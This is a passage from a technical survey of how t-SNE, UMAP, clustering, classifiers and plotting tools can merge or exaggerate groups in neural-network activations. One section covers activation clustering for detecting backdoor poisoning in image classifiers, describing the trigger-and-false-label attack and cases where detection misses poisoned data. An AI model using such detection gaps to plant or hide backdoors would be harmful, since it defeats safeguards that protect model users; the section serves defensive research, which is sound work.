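Bergam and colleagues use this to prove a limit on how isolated a point can look in a t-SNE plot. They measure isolation as the gap between an outlier and all the other points, divided by the diameter of those points (or by 1 if the diameter is less than 1). For large datasets, no finished t-SNE plot can have a value much above 3.27, even if the value in the full space is a million. In their experiments, the plotted value seldom exceeded 0.2, and some plots placed outliers inside the main cloud of points.

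One test used 5,050 records of financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. Another test added about 1,100 distant outliers to the BBC articles, enough to make up a third of the data. The topic clusters hardly changed, so a reader of the plot would have had little reason to suspect that the outliers were far from everything else.

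t-SNE is much more likely to absorb rare, scattered activations into the bulk of the data than to absorb a distant cluster. Outliers scattered in random directions around the data are further from one another than from the bulk, so their nearest neighbours are in the bulk. In a compact group with more members than the perplexity, each point's nearest neighbours can be in the same group, and the graph then keeps the group separate.

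### Merges that arise during placement

Even a graph with clear groups can produce a poor plot. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that t-SNE's objective is non-convex, which makes the result sensitive to the starting positions and settings. Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, an arrangement that no small move improves even though a better one exists. If part of a cluster starts on the wrong side of another cluster, it may have to move through that cluster to rejoin the rest of its own, and repulsion can prevent this.

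Linderman and Steinerberger demonstrate this with points along a straight line in three dimensions. From random starting positions, t-SNE with default settings produced a tangled line that later moves could not straighten. Much stronger early exaggeration recovered the line. Tangling puts points from distant parts of the line side by side, creating false neighbours even though the graph is simple.

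Random starting layouts also affect where whole clusters end up. *Modeling Heterogeneous Mediation Effects in Survival Analysis via an Interpretable M-Learner Framework* (2026) cites Cai and Ma's finding that t-SNE is reliable for which points belong to a cluster, but not for where clusters sit relative to each other. Two clusters that touch on the plot may not be close in the full space. UMAP usually starts from a layout computed from its graph. Damrich and Hamprecht cite research that attributes UMAP's better large-scale structure to this starting layout. In that research, t-SNE also captured more large-scale structure when it started from a similar layout.

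Better starting positions don't help if the objective itself favours a bad arrangement. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, give five real datasets as evidence that it can. They first checked that the neighbour graphs contained clear groups by sorting the links by cluster, which showed far more links within the groups than between them. They then ran t-SNE for 10,000 moves, ten times the default:

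| Dataset | Points | Dimensions | What t-SNE showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle sensor records | 58,000 | 9 | one diamond with many small groups |
| Engine data from a neural network competition | 126,701 | 22 | one diamond with many small groups |
| Radar profiles of forests | 120,024 | 8,192 | one diamond with many small groups |
| Single-cell measurements | 1,000,000 | 17 | nearly a single ball |
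| Simulated particle collisions | 11,000,000 | 28 | a hairball |

In the first three plots, the main clusters were both merged and split. Yang, Chen and Corander tried perplexities from 10 to 150 on these datasets and different tail shapes for the similarity on the plane, but the main clusters still didn't appear. Other optimisation algorithms usually reached a lower divergence without making the clusters visible. A different method, stochastic cluster embedding, did show the clusters, but its arrangements had a higher t-SNE divergence than t-SNE's own. For these datasets, then, minimising t-SNE's divergence can favour arrangements that hide the clusters over some that show them.

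The divergence is therefore a poor guide for choosing between plots of the same data. If a plot shows one group where a researcher expected two, checking the precision and recall of the neighbour graph can help show whether the distinction was lost when the graph was built or when the points were placed.

### When t-SNE provably keeps clusters apart

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE can show clusters correctly under certain conditions. Linderman and Steinerberger's proof covers the early exaggeration phase. It requires every pair of points within a cluster to have a weight of at least 1/(10*nc*), where *n* is the total number of points and *c* is the number in the cluster. The points must also start close together on the plane, and the exaggeration must suit the data. Under these conditions, each cluster shrinks exponentially fast to a small ball, whose size depends on how strongly the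 cluster is linked to other clusters.

Two clusters could still merge if they shrink to the same place. Linderman and Steinerberger argue that this is extremely unlikely when the points start at random positions, but they do not prove it. They therefore treat the number of separate groups on the plane as a lower bound on the number of clusters in the data.

Arora and colleagues closed this gap by tracking the centre of each cluster and proving that the centres stay apart. They call a plot a full visualisation if every point is at least twice as far from points in other clusters as from points in its own. Early exaggeration achieves this with a probability of at least 99% if the data meet several conditions:

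- The clusters are roughly spherical, so that most distances within a cluster are similar and none are much shorter.
- Every distance between points in different clusters exceeds the typical distance within either cluster by a margin that grows with log *n*.
- No cluster is smaller than a tenth of the average cluster size.
- The number of clusters is much smaller than the fifth root of *n*.

For round Gaussian clusters with a standard deviation of 1 in *d* dimensions, the required separation grows roughly as *d* to the power of ¼, while the radius of a cluster grows as √*d*. In 512 dimensions, these are 4.8 and 22.6, ignoring constants and logarithms. Random projection to two dimensions needs a larger separation, comparable to the radius.

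Under the last condition, the theorem would cover 50,000 activations only if they formed far fewer than nine clusters, because the fifth root of 50,000 is 8.7. The theorem also requires an exaggeration that grows faster than √*n*, but the usual value is 12 regardless of the dataset's size.

Real data often fail the conditions. Yang, Chen and Corander found that at the default perplexity of 30, 90% of within-cluster pairs in the shuttle data and 65% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had weights below Linderman and Steinerberger's threshold. Raising the perplexity to 500 reduced these figures to 51% and 14%, but the researchers warn that large values blur the boundaries between clusters until only one clump remains. Arora and colleagues' separation condition failed for all nine datasets tested, including two artificial ones, at every tolerance setting.

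The theorems' guarantees don't apply to most real datasets, but t-SNE may still separate the clusters in those datasets, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Linderman and Steinerberger themselves used MNIST digits as an example of t-SNE working well.

Li and Mossel study random points on a high-dimensional sphere and prove that the divergence is lowest when nearly all of them are squeezed into a tiny region. The result still holds if a thin band around the equator is removed, leaving two caps that Arora and colleagues' theorem suggests t-SNE should separate. Both results might hold because the caps are separate within the tiny region, because they separate during early exaggeration and mix again later, or because gradient descent stops at a local minimum that looks better than the true optimum. Li and Mossel's small experiments mostly support the first explanation, but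 the plot changed considerably after early exaggeration, so a guarantee for that phase may not apply to the finished plot.

### A visible gap is weak evidence too

The same methods can exaggerate a difference between groups. Bergam and colleagues start from the fact that adding a constant *C* to every squared distance does not change *p*(*j*|*i*). Each exponential in the formula is multiplied by exp(−*C*/2*σ*ᵢ²), which cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The neighbour graph and the set of possible plots therefore stay the same.

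Suppose the squared distances are 1 within clusters and 9 between them. The distances are then 1 and 3, and the silhouette score is 0.67. Adding 99 to every squared distance gives 100 and 108, or distances of 10 and about 10.4, and the score drops to 0.04. Both datasets have the same possible t-SNE plots. Bergam and colleagues prove that any clustered dataset has such an "impostor", with a silhouette score as close to zero as we like and the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. They built one from measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its plot was essentially indistinguishable from the plot of the original data.

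They also prove a converse, that any two possible t-SNE plots can come from two datasets whose distances are almost identical. Starting from 200 points that were all equally far apart, they changed the squared distances by no more than 1% and produced very different plots.

These results show that the size of a gap on the plot doesn't measure the separation in the full space, but the groups can still be real. For example, one way to add *C* to every squared distance is to give each point an extra coordinate of its own, with the value √(*C*/2) for that point and zero for all the others. This leaves the original coordinates, and the clusters in them, unchanged. Noise in many dimensions has a similar effect on the distances, and Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that t-SNE's insensitivity to such noise may be useful.

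For example, a classifier can almost perfectly separate the round clusters in 512 dimensions from the previous section, even though they are barely farther from each other than their own points are. Typical distances are 32 within a cluster and 32.6 between clusters, which gives a silhouette score of about 0.02. A t-SNE plot with a wide gap between the clusters would correctly show two distinct groups but exaggerate the difference in distance.

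t-SNE may also split a single cluster into pieces, which is a separate problem from merging. This can happen when the perplexity is much smaller than the number of points in a long or curved cluster, because points at opposite ends then have almost no link. The many small groups in the shuttle plot are an extreme example.

### What the theorems leave open about activations

The impostor and poison-point theorems prove that misleading datasets exist, but do not establish how often a trained network produces one. Although the BBC experiment used real activations, the researchers constructed the points that damaged the plot. To estimate the risk in practice, someone would have to look for naturally occurring activations that are close neighbours of several clusters, remove them and see whether the plot changes.

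Many analysts reduce their data with PCA before running t-SNE. The invariance is then only approximate, because adding a constant to the squared distances can change which components PCA keeps. Bergam and colleagues tested t-SNE with this PCA step on 1,000 points from two clusters in 100 dimensions and still found datasets with similar plots but very different silhouette scores. PCA can also merge clusters before t-SNE begins, for the reasons in the previous section.

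Li and Mossel's collapse theorem is further from ordinary practice. It assumes that points are spread evenly over a sphere, whereas researchers study activations because they expect them to have structure. It also assumes the same width *σ* for every point, but t-SNE normally adjusts each width to the perplexity.

The positive theorems are no easier to apply. Arora and colleagues' guarantee does not cover Wen and colleagues' data, because the carry strands appear to be elongated and there were thirty of them among 10,000 activations, more than the fifth root of 10,000, which is about 6.3. Even so, t-SNE showed the strands, and the evidence that they were real came from the classifier trained on the full activations.

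## How classifiers and clustering algorithms merge groups in projected data

t-SNE kept the carry strands of Qwen3-4B apart, but a clustering algorithm or a trained classifier that works on the projected points can still merge groups that the projection preserved. Each algorithm follows a fixed rule, which largely determines the groups it will merge.

### k-means and nearest centroid

k-means divides the points into *k* clusters so that the total squared distance from each point to the mean of its cluster is as small as possible. A large, spread-out group contributes far more to this total than a small, tight one. Cutting a large group in half can therefore reduce the total more than separating two small groups.

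Suppose a projection shows three round groups of 5,000, 500 and 50 points, and we ask for three clusters. The largest group has a standard deviation of 1 in each direction and lies far from the other two. The two smaller groups have a standard deviation of 0.3, and their means are 3 apart, or ten standard deviations, so all three groups are easy to see in the plot.

Joining two groups of *a* and *b* points whose means are a distance *d* apart adds *d*²*ab*/(*a* + *b*) to the total. For the two small groups, this is

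9 × (500 × 50)/550 ≈ 409

Cutting a round Gaussian group of *n* points through the middle puts the mean of each half about 0.8 standard deviations from the old mean, which reduces the total by 2*nσ*²/π. For the largest group, this is

2 × 5,000/π ≈ 3,183

The best solution therefore splits the largest group in two and gives the small groups a single label. Its total is about 7,325, compared with 10,099 for the correct grouping.

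Running k-means more times makes this error more likely. Each run starts from random centres and can stop at a solution that doesn't have the lowest total squared distance from points to their centres. If a run starts with one centre in each group, it stays at the correct grouping. But people usually run k-means many times and keep the solution with the lowest total, which here is the merged grouping.

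A slightly larger *k* doesn't help either. With four clusters, the best solution cuts the largest group into three, which lowers the objective by about another 2,188. Cutting it into a fourth piece would lower the objective by a further 995. Both reductions exceed the 409 from separating the small groups. With three clusters, the best solution would separate the small groups only if they were at least 8.4 apart, or 28 standard deviations.

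Nearest centroid is the supervised counterpart of k-means. It computes the mean of each labelled group and gives every new point the label of the nearest mean. Because the labels fix the centres, the method would separate all three groups in this example. It can mislabel many points when groups differ in spread, because it draws the boundary halfway between the means. If two groups have means 4 apart and standard deviations of 3 and 0.3, about 25% of the wide group gets the narrow group's label.

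### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture model treats the points as draws from several bell-shaped distributions, called components. Each has its own mean, covariance and share of the data, and the fitting algorithm looks for the values that make the observed points most probable.

This rule handles the k-means example correctly. Fitting the two small groups with separate components instead of one raises the log-likelihood (the logarithm of that probability) by about 445. Splitting the largest group barely raises it, because one component already describes that group well. Analysts often choose the number of components with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each extra parameter. The penalty for an extra component in two dimensions is about 26 here, far less than 445, so this criterion would also keep the small groups apart.

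Gaussian mixture models fit non-Gaussian groups less well, and t-SNE and UMAP often produce curved groups. A single component fits a crescent badly, so the model may use two or three. If the analyst has fixed the number of components, this leaves fewer for the other groups, and one component may end up covering two of them. When the number is set by a selection criterion instead, the model is more likely to split the crescent than to merge other groups.

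### Density clustering

HDBSCAN looks for dense regions, so it can follow curved groups and doesn't need to know how many there are. It works in four steps:

1. For each point, it finds the core distance, which is the distance to the point's *m*-th nearest neighbour. Points in sparse regions have large core distances.
2. It replaces the distance between two points with the largest of three numbers: their actual distance and their two core distances.
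3. It links all the points using the shortest of these adjusted distances, then removes the links from longest to shortest, so that the data break into smaller and smaller pieces.
4. When a piece breaks in two, it counts the halves as separate clusters only if both reach a minimum size. From all the candidates, it keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of densities.

Two groups can merge if a trail of points connects them. Core distances offer some protection when the trail is thin. In a single-file trail with points 0.1 apart, a point's ten nearest neighbours extend five places in each direction. With *m* = 10, HDBSCAN therefore treats the trail's links as 0.5 long and removes them well before the links inside a dense group. A thick trail can still merge the groups, because its points have enough close neighbours to keep their core distances short. Raising *m* breaks more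 trails, but if *m* exceeds the size of a small group, the core distances of its points extend into the neighbouring group, much as neighbourhoods do when perplexity is too high.

HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size causes merges even where no bridge connects the groups. If we set it to 100 in the k-means example, the group of 50 can't form a cluster. When that group separates from the group of 500, HDBSCAN treats its points as dropping out of a continuing cluster. In the widely used implementation, these points can keep the cluster's label with a low membership strength, so an analyst who reads only the labels sees one cluster of 550.

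Hierarchical clustering starts with single points and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters. Its sensitivity to bridges between groups depends on how it measures the distance between clusters. Single linkage uses the smallest distance between any two members, so one trail of points is enough to join two groups. Complete linkage uses the largest distance. *Improving Problem Identification via Automated Log Clustering using Dimensionality Reduction* (Rosenberg and Moonen, 2018) compared four such rules for grouping the logs of failed software tests by cause and found that complete linkage performed best.

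### Nearest neighbours and label propagation

A *k*-nearest-neighbours classifier gives each point the most common label among its *k* nearest labelled examples. A group with too few labelled examples can therefore be mislabelled, however isolated it is. If *k* = 15 and a group has only seven labelled examples, at least eight of each point's neighbours come from outside the group. If those eight share a label, the whole group gets that label. Giving closer neighbours more weight reduces the problem.

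Label propagation needs fewer labels because it also uses the unlabelled points. One version, OPF-Semi, connects every pair of points and scores each path by the length of its longest step. Each unlabelled point gets the label of the labelled example that reaches it by the path with the lowest score. A label can therefore spread far through a dense group in short steps, but crossing a gap takes a long step, which raises the path's score.

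Spreading labels works well if every group contains at least one labelled example. If a group has none, a label from another group has to spread across the gap, and it can then spread through the whole group with no further penalty.

### Linear and kernel classifiers

A linear classifier draws straight boundaries, so it can merge groups that look clearly separate in the plot. Suppose four groups sit at the corners of a square, and groups at opposite corners share a label. Any single straight line gives at least one whole group the wrong label.

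Kernel classifiers can draw curved boundaries. A common kind scores each point by adding up its similarity to the labelled examples, weighted by label. Similarity falls with distance along a Gaussian curve. If this curve is wider than the gap between two groups, examples from a large group also influence the scores in a small one. The settings that prevent overfitting usually limit the weight of each example, so five examples may not outweigh several hundred nearby.

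### Groups that have no label

All of these classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels. Suppose a researcher trains one on projected activations from English and French text, then applies it to activations from English, French and German text. Even if the German activations form a separate cluster, the classifier must label them English or French, usually according to which labelled group is nearest.

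A classifier may be highly confident even when it merges a new group with a known one. Suppose English is centred at −2 and French at +2 on one axis, each with a standard deviation of 1. The ideal linear classifier then gives a point at position *x* log-odds of 4*x* in favour of French, which is a probability of 99.97% at the centre of the French group. If the German group lies at +5, the log-odds there are 20, so the classifier is more confident that German is French than it is about typical French. This happens because its confidence measures distance from the boundary, not similarity to known examples.

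A nearest-neighbour classifier can be just as misleading, since all 15 neighbours may be French points. Far from the data, the Gaussian kernel classifier's similarities are all close to zero, so only a constant term remains and all distant groups get the same default label.

Benato, Gomes and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Automatic Data Annotation guided by Feature Space Projection*, used a confidence score for OPF-Semi that catches some of these cases. If the winning label reaches a point at cost *A* and the best competing label at cost *B*, the confidence is

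*c* = 1 − *A*/(*A* + *B*)

Because *A* is never larger than *B*, the score can't fall below 0.5. Suppose an unlabelled group lies 2 away from the French examples, and the English examples lie 6 beyond the French ones. Then *A* is 2 and *B* is 6, so the unlabelled group is labelled French with a confidence of 0.75. If the group were 10 away from the French examples instead, the largest step on the path from either language would be 10, so *A* and *B* would be equal and the confidence would drop to 0.5. The score therefore flags a remote unlabelled group but can miss one close to a labelled group. Benato and colleagues set their threshold for trusting a label at 0.5 or 0.6.

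A more direct safeguard is to leave a point unlabelled if it lies too far from every labelled example. This only detects groups that the projection has kept apart from the labelled ones.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses clustering to find poisoned training data. In the attack it studies, someone adds images with a small mark and a false label to the training set, and the network learns to give that label to any image with the mark. The network then gives the label to poisoned and clean images for different reasons, so their activations should form separate groups.

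The method collects the activations of the last hidden layer and divides them by label. It reduces each set to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, a linear method for finding statistically independent directions, and then runs k-means with *k* = 2. On MNIST digits with 10% of the data poisoned, the two clusters separated the clean images from the poisoned ones with 99.97% accuracy. The same procedure on the raw images reached 58.6%. Reducing to six or fourteen dimensions worked about equally well.

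Chen and colleagues trained a network with the digits 7, 8 and 9 as a single class and poisoned that class with images of 4, 5 and 6. With *k* = 2, k-means had to merge some of these groups. It separated the poisoned images from the clean ones with 99.9% accuracy, so it put the 7s, 8s and 9s together. This is a merging error with respect to the original digits, but it is the right result for finding poisoned images. The three digits also lay much closer together in the activations, presumably because the network was never trained to distinguish them.

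k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so Chen and colleagues needed another test to decide whether the division meant anything. They tried three:

- **Retraining.** Train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the images left out. Clean images mostly get their given label back, while poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from.
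- **Relative size.** Poison usually forms a small cluster, whereas clean classes tended to divide more evenly, at worst 70/30.
- **Silhouette score.** Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33, and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11.

Retraining worked best. The silhouette ranges overlap, so no threshold could separate all the poisoned classes from the clean ones.

Later papers confirm that separating the groups is easier than deciding whether there are two. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks (2020)* finds that the method removes poisoned samples relatively well if the analyst already knows which class to examine, but that its own detection step missed more than half of the attacks in tests on one network design. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models (2022)*, the silhouette scores of clean sets overlapped with those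 of sets containing backdoor samples, and many clean sets scored among the highest.

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested a version of activation clustering that uses PCA and flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class. On small chest X-rays, it detected at least 99.5% of the poisoned images on average at every poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10, it detected 92% and 96% at the two lower rates but none at the highest, where half of the affected class was poisoned.

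The size limit probably explains the failure. If k-means divided that class correctly, each cluster would hold about half of the images, and the rule would ignore both. Tamang did not check whether k-means had done this. The method also made the opposite error in two of five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, flagging about 3% of the images, possibly because it had found visual subgroups within a class.

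Activation clustering is still in use. *SCRUB-FL (2026)* defends networks that many parties train together without sharing their data. It combines activation clustering with a second detection method and treats an image as suspicious if either method flags it.

### Spreading labels on a t-SNE plot

Benato and colleagues wanted to train image classifiers with very few labels. They compressed images of handwritten digits and intestinal parasites with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a shorter list of numbers. They then used t-SNE to reduce these lists to two dimensions and spread labels from 3% of the images to another 67%.

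The researchers compared two methods of spreading labels, each in both the full feature space and the t-SNE plot. One was OPF-Semi. The other was LapSVM, a kernel classifier that also uses unlabelled points and favours similar scores for neighbours. Some datasets also contained impurities, which are specks that look much like parasites. The table gives the percentage of spread labels that were correct:

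| Dataset | OPF-Semi, full space | OPF-Semi, t-SNE | LapSVM, full space | LapSVM, t-SNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 76.3 | 79.7 | 9.6 | 57.4 |
| Worm eggs | 94.8 | 98.3 | 88.6 | 76.8 |
| Protozoan cysts | 80.2 | 83.8 | 52.2 | 78.8 |
| Worm larvae and impurities | 91.9 | 92.4 | 88.3 | 12.7 |
| Worm eggs and impurities | 50.5 | 73.0 | 65.4 | 14.6 |
| Protozoan cysts and impurities | 46.9 | 60.5 | 62.3 | 12.9 |

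OPF-Semi did better on the t-SNE plot for all six datasets, while LapSVM did much worse on it for three of them. Both methods used the same projection, and OPF-Semi recovered the distinctions that LapSVM lost, so those distinctions must still have been partly present in the plot.

In the larvae results, the two groups appear to have merged almost completely. The dataset in *Linking data separation, visual separation, and classifier performance* (Benato, Falcão and Telea, 2023) has 446 larvae and 3,068 impurities, so larvae make up 12.7% of the images. LapSVM's accuracy on the t-SNE plot was also 12.7%, which suggests that it labelled nearly every image a larva. Its 88.3% accuracy in the full space is little better than the 87.3% it would get by labelling every image an impurity. The final classifiers also did little or no better than chance. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement,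 was 0 after training on the plot's labels and 0.12 after training on those from the full space.

Benato and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that the t-SNE plot retains all the information needed to spread labels and build a good classifier. For the larvae, OPF-Semi's labels were slightly more accurate on the plot than in the full space, but the final classifier was worse (a kappa of 0.57, against 0.60). When the final classifier was a support vector machine, it did better on four of the six datasets with only the few true labels than with the t-SNE labels added. The researchers also did not measure how much t-SNE had distorted the data. UMAP gave worse results than t-SNE overall.

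A person recovered some of the lost accuracy by reviewing low-confidence points, looking at the images as well as the plot, and the final classifier improved on all six datasets. Only one person did the labelling, so it's unclear how much the classifier would improve with other labellers.

In *Semi-supervised deep learning based on label propagation in a 2D embedded space (2020)*, Benato, Gomes and colleagues trained an image network on a few labelled images, projected its activations with t-SNE, used OPF-Semi to spread the labels to the unlabelled images, and retrained the network on all the labels. They ran this cycle five times. With 1% of the images labelled, the share of spread labels that were correct rose from 75% after the first cycle to 81% after the fifth on MNIST, and from 22% to 31% on CIFAR-10. It stayed at about 85% for cysts with impurities.

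This loop can repair a merge or make it permanent. In one run on the cysts, a class was separate in the first cycle, labelled examples of another class became attached to it in the second, and the two separated again from the third onwards. But Benato and colleagues warn that labelling errors can stall the loop. If two groups share a wrong label for long enough, the network may learn to treat them alike, and the groups then merge in the activations themselves as well as in the analysis.

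A clear gap between groups on the plot is a better guide here than the lack of one. Benato, Falcão and Telea write that the success of this approach "strongly depends" on how well the classes separate in the projection. They also cite earlier research in which medium or high visible separation went with higher classification accuracy, but low separation was not a useful guide.

### When projecting first helps

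Clustering in the full space avoids projection errors, but the groups can be hard to find there. In the example of round clusters in 512 dimensions, points were almost as close to the other cluster as to their own, so distances give an algorithm little information about which points belong together. A projection that removes noisy directions can make such groups much easier to find.

*Assessing the impact of dimensionality reduction on clustering performance* (Amate, Lounissi and colleagues, 2026) compared clustering in projected data with clustering in the full space, using 1,165 artificial datasets and 20 real ones. It combined five projection methods with four clustering algorithms. Each projection kept a quarter of the dimensions, half of them, or one fewer than the number of clusters (but at least two).

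The paper scores each result with the adjusted Rand index, which compares the clusters with the known groups. The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping. The table shows the average change in the index for kernel PCA, a nonlinear version of PCA, when it kept one dimension fewer than the number of clusters. The paper gives these changes as percentages, but they match the absolute differences in its scores.

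| Clustering algorithm | Artificial data | Real data | Real datasets improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | +0.15 | +0.02 | 60% |
| Hierarchical | +0.36 | +0.11 | 80% |
| Gaussian mixture | +0.12 | −0.04 | 40% |
| OPTICS (density clustering) | +0.27 | +0.15 | 75% |

Density clustering gained the most from projection on real data, and it often found no plausible groups in the full space. On one family of elongated artificial clusters, kernel PCA raised the score of OPTICS from 0.002 to 0.688. Amate and colleagues also cite a simulation study in which UMAP markedly improved HDBSCAN but made little difference to k-means or hierarchical clustering.

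On the real data, all five projection methods lowered the average score of Gaussian mixtures, by 0.03 to 0.06, at every number of dimensions. A mixture can learn which directions are noisy, so it has less to gain from a projection, but it can still lose a distinction that the projection removes.

The choice of projection affects clustering as much as the choice of algorithm. Ordinary PCA improved k-means on only 18% to 26% of the artificial datasets and slightly lowered its average score. On the elongated clusters, k-means scored 0.91 in the full space but only 0.43 after Isomap, which tries to preserve distances along the neighbour graph. The index doesn't separate the loss caused by merging clusters from the loss caused by splitting them.

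These results only partly apply to network activations. The study included no activations. It also left out t-SNE and UMAP because their results vary between runs and depend heavily on the settings. Its real datasets had at most 166 dimensions and 2,310 points. Amate and colleagues also used the true number of clusters to set the smallest projection and to choose among the OPTICS results, but someone exploring a network usually doesn't know that number.

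Clustering and plotting can use different projections. Chen and colleagues clustered in ten dimensions and plotted in three. With separate projections, a merge in the plot doesn't affect the cluster labels, and colouring the plot by those labels can reveal a group that the plot alone would hide.

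## How merged clusters appear in visualisation tools

Two merged clusters look like one cluster, so readers have to rely on indirect signs of a merge and know which steps in making the picture could have caused it. Some of these steps come after the projection and can make two groups look like one even when their projected coordinates are separate.

### Overplotting

When two groups touch in a crowded part of a scatterplot, the reader sees a solid patch, because even the sparser strip between them has enough dots to fill it. A plot 1,000 pixels wide and high has a million pixels, and a dot five pixels across covers about 20 of them, so 50,000 dots could cover the whole plot once. Activations usually crowd into a small part of the plane, where the dots pile up many layers deep.

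Transparent dots help only at the right opacity. Where *k* dots of opacity *a* overlap, the combined opacity is 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ. At 10% opacity, 100 overlapping dots give 99.997% and 50 give 99.5%, so nobody could see that one place holds half as many points as the other. At 1% opacity, the values are 63% and 39%, and the difference becomes visible. But a single dot is then almost invisible, so a small, scattered group may disappear.

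When dots have different colours, the drawing order also matters, because the last category drawn can cover the others. *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from Apple for browsing large sets of vectors, which blends colours the same way regardless of drawing order. The tool can also draw a density map with contour lines around crowded regions.

A density map spreads each point over a small bell-shaped area, and the width of this area affects how many groups appear. Two equal round Gaussian groups with standard deviation *s* and centres *d* apart have separate peaks only if

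*d* > 2√(*s*² + *h*²)

where *h* is the standard deviation of the smoothing. If *s* = 1 and *d* = 4, the peaks merge once *h* reaches about 1.7, even though the coordinates haven't changed.

### Outliers and axis scaling

Plotting software usually fits the axes to the most extreme points. If an outlier's distance from the main mass of points is 100 times the width of that mass, the mass takes up only about 10 pixels on a plot 1,000 pixels wide, enough for two five-pixel dots side by side.

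*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* gives an example of this in its UMAP plots of LLaMA-7B's internal states. The plots compare the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, with those of MLP layers, which process each token separately. The paper's GPT-2 plots were stable, but in three of the six LLaMA plots it shows, outliers stretched the scale and compressed the main mass of points, moderately in two plots and to a small spot in the third. The attention and MLP outputs still formed separate regions within the main mass every time, so the scaling made the distinction harder to see without removing it.

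The researchers traced some of the outliers in one plot back to the text and found them in two of the 15 passages they examined. One passage had a single outlier among its 90,068 states, at the full stop after a recipe title. The other had 137, nearly all at vertical bars. UMAP placed the outliers from both passages almost on top of each other, so two different kinds of unusual state appeared as one distant speck. The cosine similarity between the full stop and one of the bars was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, while two bars typically had a similarity of around 0.9.

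The researchers spent a day adjusting settings without eliminating the outliers, and never found their cause. Fitting UMAP to 500,000 states instead of 100,000 made extreme outliers almost certain.

Very long vectors are a better-understood cause of squeezed plots. In both models, the first token of a text produces a much longer vector than the others, which can dominate PCA or any projection based on ordinary distance. The researchers either left that token out or rescaled every vector to length 1. But after rescaling, two groups that differ only in the length of their vectors become identical.

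### Grid cells that average two groups

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) shows activations as pictures instead of dots. The researchers ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, an image classifier, and recorded the activation at one random position in each. They used UMAP to arrange these activations on a plane, divided the plane into a grid, and averaged the full activation vectors in each cell. For each cell, they then generated an image that would produce roughly the same activation as the average. The atlas is a map of these small pictures, with regions for fur, water, plants and printed text.

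If a cell contains two groups of activations, a single picture represents both. Suppose the groups' activations have the same length and point in perpendicular directions. If the groups are the same size, the average activation has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each, and the picture may look like a blend. If one group makes up nine-tenths of the activations, the average has a similarity of 0.99 to that group and 0.11 to the other, and the picture will probably show only the larger group.

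Carter and colleagues acknowledge that the wrong cell size can hide important features. In some of their examples, zooming in makes the cells smaller, which can reveal groups that a larger cell averaged together. They also tried clustering methods such as k-means instead of the grid, but found the resulting pictures harder to interpret.

A blended picture can also be correct. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, sand and water had separate pictures, but a later layer had one picture combining them. Carter and colleagues suggest that the network had merged the two concepts. This is plausible because "sandbar" is one of the network's classes, but averaging sand and water activations could produce a similar picture. Checking the individual activations in the cell would show which explanation is right.

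Another picture seemed to represent both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's open mouth. To test this, the researchers pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the classifier's answer changed to "great white shark". They tried ten patches based on similar comparisons on 1,000 images of the relevant class, and changed the answer to the intended one about two times in five. Some mixed pictures therefore do show features that the network uses for several unrelated things.

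### Outlines and colours

An outline around a group is useful for finding merges only if it isn't computed from the plotted positions. Embedding Atlas finds clusters from the density of points in the plane, so when the projection merges two groups, the tool will normally treat them as one cluster.

*ChannelExplorer* instead clusters the images' activations before projection and draws the clusters as outlines on the plot. Overlapping outlines can therefore reveal a merge, as in the earlier example of groups that overlapped only in the plane. In another case, an outline stretched across the plot to include a point that the projection had placed far from the rest of its class.

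Unless the user sets the number of clusters, the tool uses X-means, a version of k-means that determines the number automatically. Users can rerun the clustering from different starting points, and a division that changes every time is weak evidence of separate groups. A bar chart shows which classes each cluster contains.

*ChannelExplorer* can also compare images without a projection. It lists the most active channels for each image, then scores a pair of images by dividing the number of channels their lists share by the number that appear on at least one list. Two lists of 20 channels with 10 in common would score 10/30, or 0.33.

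Before the projection begins, the tool reduces each channel from a grid of values covering the positions in an image to a single number, such as its total strength. This discards where in the image the channel was active, so two groups of images that activate the same channels equally strongly but in different places end up with identical values.

Colouring points by a classifier's labels can also hide a merge, because two groups that the classifier labels the same get the same colour. For example, colouring by the network's own prediction would give Yang and colleagues' deer and trucks the same colour.

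Colour is more useful when it shows something that neither the projection nor the classifier used, such as the original class, the source document or the token's position in the text. A blob with a different colour in each half shows that the projection has preserved at least part of the distinction. If the colours are thoroughly mixed, either the projection lost the distinction or the layer never encoded it.

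A blob of one colour may still contain two groups, because the labels can be too broad. *ChannelExplorer* describes a test with 20 photographs from each of several ImageNet classes, in which the ox class formed two clusters, one of musk oxen and one of bulls.

### Automatic text labels

Embedding Atlas also labels its clusters with words. According to Context7's *Embedding Atlas*, a machine-generated summary of the documentation, the tool chooses these words by TF-IDF, a score that favours words common in one group and rare elsewhere. If a merged cluster contains nine recipes for every chemistry text, recipe words will probably dominate the label, which will look precise and correct. An even mixture is more likely to produce an odd combination of words, or vague words that both kinds of text use, such as "heat" and "add".

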